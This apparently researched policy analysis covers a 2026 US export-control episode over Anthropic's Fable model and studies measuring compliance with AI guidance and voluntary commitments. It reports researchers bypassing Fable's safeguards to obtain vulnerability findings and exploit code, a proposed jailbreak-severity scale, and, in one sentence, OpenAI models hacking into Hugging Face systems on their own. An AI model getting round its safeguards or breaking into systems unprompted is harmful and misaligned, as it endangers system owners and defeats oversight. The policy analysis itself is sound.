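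The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could bypass Fable's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and reports that eight other models, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead attributed the controls to the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

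Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can be right that a flaw is minor and still handle the government badly. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic handled the government badly without a record of the calls. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, which makes the government's motives harder to judge. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision followed from the government's evaluation of the model's risks.

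On June 26 Commerce let selected organizations use Mythos again. By June 30 it had lifted the controls on Fable, and public access returned the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

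### Did guidance play a part?

The export controls directive to Anthropic apparently wasn't based on a NIST document. Mayer Brown lists its legal grounds as a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies and a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The directive letter isn't public, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out, but nobody who has described it mentions AI 800-1 or any other NIST document. The framework under Executive Order 14409 didn't exist yet.

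The June letter rested on a new legal basis because it treated remote use of a model as an export. Commerce's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have required licenses to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but weights are files that someone can copy and carry abroad. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department took the opposite view of cloud software from the one in the letter. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power now. A customer with employees in Canada sued over the letter, but the courts may never settle the question because the controls lasted less than three weeks.

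The export bureau could act this fast because it used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for a particular export. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler told the committee that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. When asked who had assessed the model, he pointed to CAISI.

So CAISI's testers may have influenced this decision more than anything CAISI has written, though it's unclear what they advised. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion is accurate, the original restriction is harder to justify.

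CAISI's earlier involvement didn't protect Anthropic either. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the American and British governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The model went offline three days after launch because of a narrower technique.

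Written guidance could have been useful at exactly this point. Anthropic notes that there is no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, so governments have no standard for when to act. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what people can do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it enables
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
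- how easily others could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first of these. The scale therefore suits the company that proposed it, which is a reason for someone else to check it. NIST would be an obvious candidate because its main job is writing measurement standards.

### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

On June 26, the day Commerce partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had asked for a limited release. According to Axios, the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

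The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this amounts to licensing, regardless of the order's text. Adam Conner wrote both that article and the October list of open questions. He works for the Center, which often opposes the administration, but he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He mainly objects that a president can now decide in secret which companies may release their models.

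The best evidence for Conner's view comes from the government. At the House hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the June order. He came close to admitting that companies can be penalized for refusing the voluntary route.

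The arrangement resembles bank supervision under SR 11-7, with the export bureau acting as the examiner. But banks could read SR 11-7 and argue with examiners about what it meant, whereas this framework isn't public and developers can't see the benchmark.

The threat is also limited because an export letter controls only foreigners' access. One stopped Fable completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreigners. A developer that verified nationality might lose much of its revenue, but it could keep serving Americans unless the government used another legal power to remove the model from the American market.

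The argument for acting this way is speed. If a model could help foreign intelligence services break into power companies, a year-long rulemaking would come too late. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set by statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It objected to the process used here and considered the flaw too narrow to justify a recall. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps.

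### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed that developers of frontier models should have controls on dangerous capabilities, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that hears from all of them. One of the controls is meant to keep models from hacking into systems on their own, as OpenAI's models had done at Hugging Face.

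A year earlier, California's legislators had cut the requirement for an outside auditor from SB 53. The companies have now promised the president that they will use one, but the accord creates no legal duty and gives the government no role in choosing the auditors or reading their reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

A broken promise could still matter in state lawsuits like California's against OpenAI. An attorney general would have an easier case against a company that advertised outside audits but never hired an auditor than against one that had promised nothing. The accord also says that writing these measures into law may eventually make sense.

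### Bills for mandatory testing

Several bills would turn some of these arrangements into legal duties, but they cover different kinds of testing. The Congressional Research Service cites the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 as a bill that would require evaluation before release. That bill addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a developer could comply without testing whether its model can hack into a bank. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is more relevant here because it covers security testing of frontier models.

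The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. Developers of the most advanced models would have to test them in an Energy Department program before release, and could owe at least $1 million for each day they broke the rule. This would give the government the power over launches that Executive Order 14409 disclaims. The American AI Security Act of September 2026 would also make testing compulsory. Conner also mentions the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at rules for restricting dangerous models.

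None of these bills seems likely to pass soon. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by January 3, 2027 expires with the current Congress, so sponsors have about four weeks left before they must start again. Trump would also have to sign any bill that passes, and he has resisted new AI safety rules. Federal bills tend to get caught up in the argument over whether they should override state laws.

Their chances after that may be better than they were before June. Developers have seen that, without a testing law, the government can instead send an unpublished letter late on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic is asking for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, complained that major policies now arrive as private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies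 instead of funding more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security.

An agency that can already stop a model by sending a letter has little reason to ask for a statute that would guarantee companies deadlines, published criteria and a right of appeal. A testing law would therefore have to come from members of Congress who want to limit both the executive branch and the developers.

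## Studies that count outcomes, and the arguments drawn from them

Several research groups have tried to measure how often people do what government documents on AI ask of them, which famous cases such as the export letter to Anthropic can't show. The groups list every instruction, recommendation or promise in a set of documents and check what became of each one. Their main results range from 27% to 86%, largely because they count different things.

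### Instructions to federal agencies

In late 2022, Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked whether agencies had carried out the AI in Government Act of 2020 and two executive orders that President Trump signed in 2019 and 2020 (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). They looked for every passage that required an official to act and assessed 45 requirements, leaving out one whose deadline hadn't passed.

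A requirement counted as implemented if public evidence showed that an agency had done it, even late. OMB, for example, got credit for a memo on regulating AI that it issued about sixteen months after the deadline. If the public record was inconclusive, the requirement was usually marked as unknown.

By this rule, agencies had implemented 12 of the 45 requirements (27%) and failed to implement 7. The status of the other 26 was unknown. Lawrence and colleagues summarize this as "fewer than 40 percent", which is true but makes the result sound better than it was.

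The statute had the worst record. Agencies had implemented one of its six requirements and missed all four of its deadlines, while they had implemented 9 of the 23 requirements in the 2019 order. Six requirements are too few to prove much, but the result is a reason not to assume that officials obey Congress more promptly than the president.

Lawrence and colleagues also searched for two documents that agencies had to publish. Eighteen months after plans for regulating AI were due, only 5 of 41 agencies had posted one. Of 220 agencies, 168 had published no inventory of their AI uses. Some of those may not have used AI, but of 49 agencies where an earlier study had identified AI use, 23 (47%) had published no inventory.

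Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that by October 2024, under OMB's first memo about agency AI, 86% of large agencies had filed a compliance plan or a written statement about their AI use, far more than the 12% that had published regulatory plans under the 2019 order. FedScoop reported that the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, commissioned the study, so it is itself a government-commissioned report.

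The contrast exaggerates the improvement because the 86% covers 35 large agencies, while the 12% covers 41 agencies with power to regulate, 19 of them independent regulators. But the gap is so wide that most of it probably reflects real improvement. The plans often lacked detail. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, only 14 specified safeguards for generative AI, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked.

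### Recommendations from two commissions

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to propose a strategy for defending the country against cyberattacks, and the commission made 82 recommendations in March 2020. A successor project, CSC 2.0, has graded their implementation every year since 2021. *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) gives the share fully implemented as 22% in 2021, 30.5% in 2022, 40.2% in 2023 and 47.6% in 2024. In 2025 the share fell for the first time, to 35.4%, as the number of fully implemented recommendations dropped from 39 to 29.

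A recommendation counts as implemented if Congress passed a law containing it, the president issued an order, or somebody took "other definitive action". This test is close to formal adoption in the four levels of uptake, and it doesn't require computer security to improve. The scorers take credit away when officials dismantle a reform, so the grades also measure whether reforms lasted.

The scorers have a stake in the results. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), CSC 2.0 works to get the recommendations implemented, and its head, Mark Montgomery, was the commission's executive director. A high score makes the commission look effective, but a falling score helps the project argue for more money and staff, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess.

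The National Security Commission on AI, which worked from 2018 to 2021, seems to have no comparable yearly scorecard. The commission counted over 19 of its recommendations in the defense act for fiscal 2021 (ExecutiveGov, 2021). That count can't be turned into a percentage without the total number of recommendations, and it doesn't show whether the Pentagon did what the act required.

In a similar exercise, the European Commission (2026) reviewed 58 recommendations on digital policy, which cover much more than AI. It graded progress on each as none, limited, notable or significant instead of using percentages. The scale suits recommendations that are never fully completed, but the Commission is partly assessing its own work.

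### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting publicly on safety. They are the best-measured example of a government asking AI companies for voluntary action, though they were promises rather than a report.

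Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all sixteen companies from documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

A "no" meant the researchers had found no sufficient public evidence, so a company that kept its promise without publishing evidence got the same score as one that broke it. This matters most for weight security, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason not to describe their defenses in detail, though at least one company could publicly answer each question on the subject.

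Some of the high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them didn't make models that generate either and passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for steps in the right direction even when a company did something that undercut those steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

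In an earlier check that Wang and colleagues summarize, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. It found more progress on testing and watermarking than on sharing information. The two studies largely agree, but neither can show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices were closer to the promises.

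### A database of soft law

Lawyers call programs like the AI RMF and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines soft law, meaning that they create expectations about conduct that the government can't directly enforce. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University built a database of 634 soft law programs for AI, which they describe in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. According to *Soft law 2.0*, a program had to fit the definition of soft law, deal with the governance of AI, and date from before the end of 2019. The AI RMF is too recent to be included.

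Governments created 36% of the programs. About 90% of all the programs dated from 2017 to 2019, which shows that institutions can produce principles and guidelines quickly. Only about 30% had a publicly mentioned mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee, an indicator or an internal procedure.

The 30% figure doesn't measure how many programs succeeded, because it would include a program whose committee never met and exclude one that changed an entire industry without a committee. But it suggests that most soft-law programs didn't publicly explain how anyone would carry them out.

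### Why the percentages can't be compared

The studies differ in what earns credit and in how they treat missing evidence.

| Study | What earns credit | If there is no public evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues | An agency did what the text required, even late | Usually "unknown" | 27% of 45 requirements |
| Stanford HAI | An agency filed a plan or statement | Not filed | 86% of 35 large agencies |
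| Ma | A law, an order or other definitive action | A low grade | 35% of 82 recommendations |
| Wang and colleagues | A company published proof | "No" | 53% average for 16 companies |
| Gutierrez and Marchant | The text mentions a mechanism | Not counted | About 30% of 634 programs |

The same event can therefore count as a success in one study and a failure in another. If the Solarium Commission had recommended the AI inventories that President Trump ordered in December 2020, its scorers could have marked the recommendation as implemented the day he signed the order. Almost two years later, Lawrence and colleagues marked the inventory requirement as not implemented because most agencies had no inventory.

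How a study treats missing evidence matters just as much. Lawrence and colleagues' figures give an implementation rate of 27% (12 of 45 requirements), which would have been 63% (12 of 19) if they had dropped the 26 requirements they couldn't check. Both figures are correct, but the lower one counts secrecy against the agencies, which seems fair when the orders were partly meant to make agencies more open.

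### How a looser rule raises the score

The Solarium scorecard's results depend heavily on the choice of grades. The scorers gave each of the commission's 116 recommendations, including those added in later papers, one of five grades. "Nearing implementation" covers recommendations that are partly carried out, or that are in a bill or draft order with a clear path to approval. "On track" includes those that are only being considered for a bill or policy.

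| What counts as success | Recommendations | Share of 116 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 42 | 36% |
| Implemented or nearing implementation | 42 + 37 = 79 | 68% |
| Implemented, nearing or on track | 79 + 18 = 97 | 84% |

The country's defenses are the same in every row. A commission that wanted to look successful could cite the bottom row, and a critic could cite the top one.

Ma writes that more than three-quarters of the 116 recommendations are implemented or nearing implementation, but the figure in the accompanying chart is 68%. It passes three-quarters only if the "on track" group is included. The yearly summaries also tend to use the middle rule. CSC 2.0's *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024) opens with a figure of about 80% for the original 82, although fewer than half were fully implemented.

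### The case for governing by report

Marchant is probably the best-known defender of soft law for AI and has argued for it since at least *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The main argument is speed, because technology changes faster than legislatures can act. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* calls this the pacing problem. The National Security Commission on AI reasoned similarly in its *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). It decided to publish recommendations every quarter because waiting a year for its final report would miss that year's budget and legislation.

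The commission's approach seems to have worked, since the 2021 defense act came out before its final report. But the Stanford counts show that a quickly written document may still take effect slowly. OMB's memo on regulating AI came out late, and most agencies ignored the part that applied to them. Guidance is quicker to write than a law, which is a good reason to write it first but a weaker reason to expect it to change behavior sooner.

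Reports also give lawmakers text they can use in bills. According to *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (Simonite, 2021), the AI commission attached draft legislative language to its recommendations, and Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, praised how many of its ideas became law. The Solarium scorecard is the best evidence for this view, because Congress adopted some of that commission's main ideas within a year, including a national cyber director in the White House.

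A counterargument is that lawmakers choose the parts that suit them. Congress gave the president a cyber director but has shown no interest in the commission's proposal to merge its own cybersecurity oversight into one committee per chamber. Proposals to impose duties on companies would presumably also struggle if the industry opposed them. None of the scorecards separates recommendations that go against the interests of powerful people from those that don't, so the overall share adopted probably overstates what a commission could achieve on AI safety requirements.

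Congress acted on the argument from expertise when it filled the AI commission with people from industry and academia as well as government. The government does lack such experts. Lawrence and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of new machine learning PhDs in 2020 went into industry and less than 2% into government. But they argue that agencies also need experts to carry out a report's advice, and that the government loses a commission's expertise when it disbands. The 2025 Stanford count supports their argument. Two-thirds of the agencies that filed plans named barriers to using AI responsibly, and shortages of money and skilled staff were among the most common.

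Gutierrez and Marchant argue that soft law can cross borders because no single jurisdiction owns it, and that its authors can revise it as conditions change. Wang and colleagues also accept that voluntary measures can help companies align their practices across legal systems and test different methods. But a common vocabulary is useful only if people mean the same thing by it. Two of Wang's team independently scored every company and disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because the commitments were so vague. Federal agencies also interpreted the word "AI" differently. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 uses, many of them scientific, while Customs and Border Protection left out a facial recognition system that it describes on its own website.

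A later edition can fix vague wording, but critics of report-driven governance point out that a new administration can also use a revision to weaken the text.

### The case against it

Critics worry that voluntary steps postpone law. When the AI commission finished its work, EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021) welcomed the commission's proposals for impact assessments and an independent auditor, but objected that the commission proposed no substantive limits for Congress to enact. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can create the illusion of significant action. The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but more than three years later Congress hasn't passed any for frontier models.

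Marchant replies that soft law can have real consequences when someone other than the government imposes them. Leading journals, for example, won't publish stem cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. Gutierrez makes a related case for using government purchasing in *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (The Regulatory Review, 2022). The Miami Herald reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the Trump administration in May 2026 to deny contracts to companies whose frontier models fail a security review.

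These are good examples of how to strengthen soft law, but they don't settle whether it delays legislation. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) describes soft law as the main form of AI governance at first, with binding laws developing later. That sequence would be consistent with guidelines either preparing the way for laws or delaying them. No study here compares places that had voluntary programs with similar places that didn't. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better.

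There is better evidence for the objection about elections. Montgomery and Ma both argue that cyber policy went backward after the change of president in 2025. Montgomery was most concerned about cuts at the cybersecurity agency CISA, which had lost around a third of its staff, according to Nextgov's *US cyber policy goals have regressed during Trump 2.0 in 'unprecedented setback'* (2025). The administration also closed a center that coordinated intelligence on cyber threats.

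Even before a policy is reversed, agencies may try less hard to implement it if they doubt it will last, as Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge. Agencies had implemented 9 of 23 requirements in Trump's 2019 order but only 2 of 16 in the order he signed in December 2020, after losing the election. This is weak evidence, because agencies had less time to carry out the later order and most of its requirements were impossible to check.

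Still, Congress established CISA by statute, and that didn't protect its budget or staff. Most of the practices OMB required for risky government AI survived the same change of president, although they were only in a memo. Repealing a law is harder than shelving a report, but either can lose the people who carry it out.

Lawrence and colleagues are also the main critics of compliance on paper. They want agencies to treat the requirements as a chance to plan, not as "boxes to tick". The Energy Department, for example, was one of the five agencies that published a regulatory plan, but it wrote "None" in every section. The 86% in the later Stanford study is open to the same objection, since a plan counted whether or not it described any safeguards. Many agencies' risk management was still unfinished at the April 2026 deadline.

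A defender could reply that paperwork gives outsiders something to check. The Department of Housing and Urban Development declared that it had no relevant AI uses, but Lawrence and colleagues could contradict it because an earlier study had identified some. Publishing the findings in December 2022 also seems to have helped. At least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation afterward, though they may have been about to do so anyway.

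The last common objection is that the companies under discussion help write the advice. The AI commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), and the commission called for more government spending on AI. Simonite argued that its work had boosted big technology companies. Funders' interests can also affect research on soft law. The Charles Koch Foundation, whose founder has long favored lighter regulation, funded the Arizona State project behind a special journal issue on the subject, according to ASU News' *ASU experts produce special Jurimetrics issue on soft law* (2021).

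Defenders of industry membership usually argue that a commission without it would know less about the technology, and that readers can judge the commission's proposals on their merits. The AI commission did recommend safeguards, such as the independent auditor, that its members' companies might have found inconvenient as suppliers. The early signers' high scores on the White House commitments fit the critics' suspicion that companies agree most readily to what they already do, but they also fit the possibility that the most careful companies volunteered first. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what each company was doing before it signed, and Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once.
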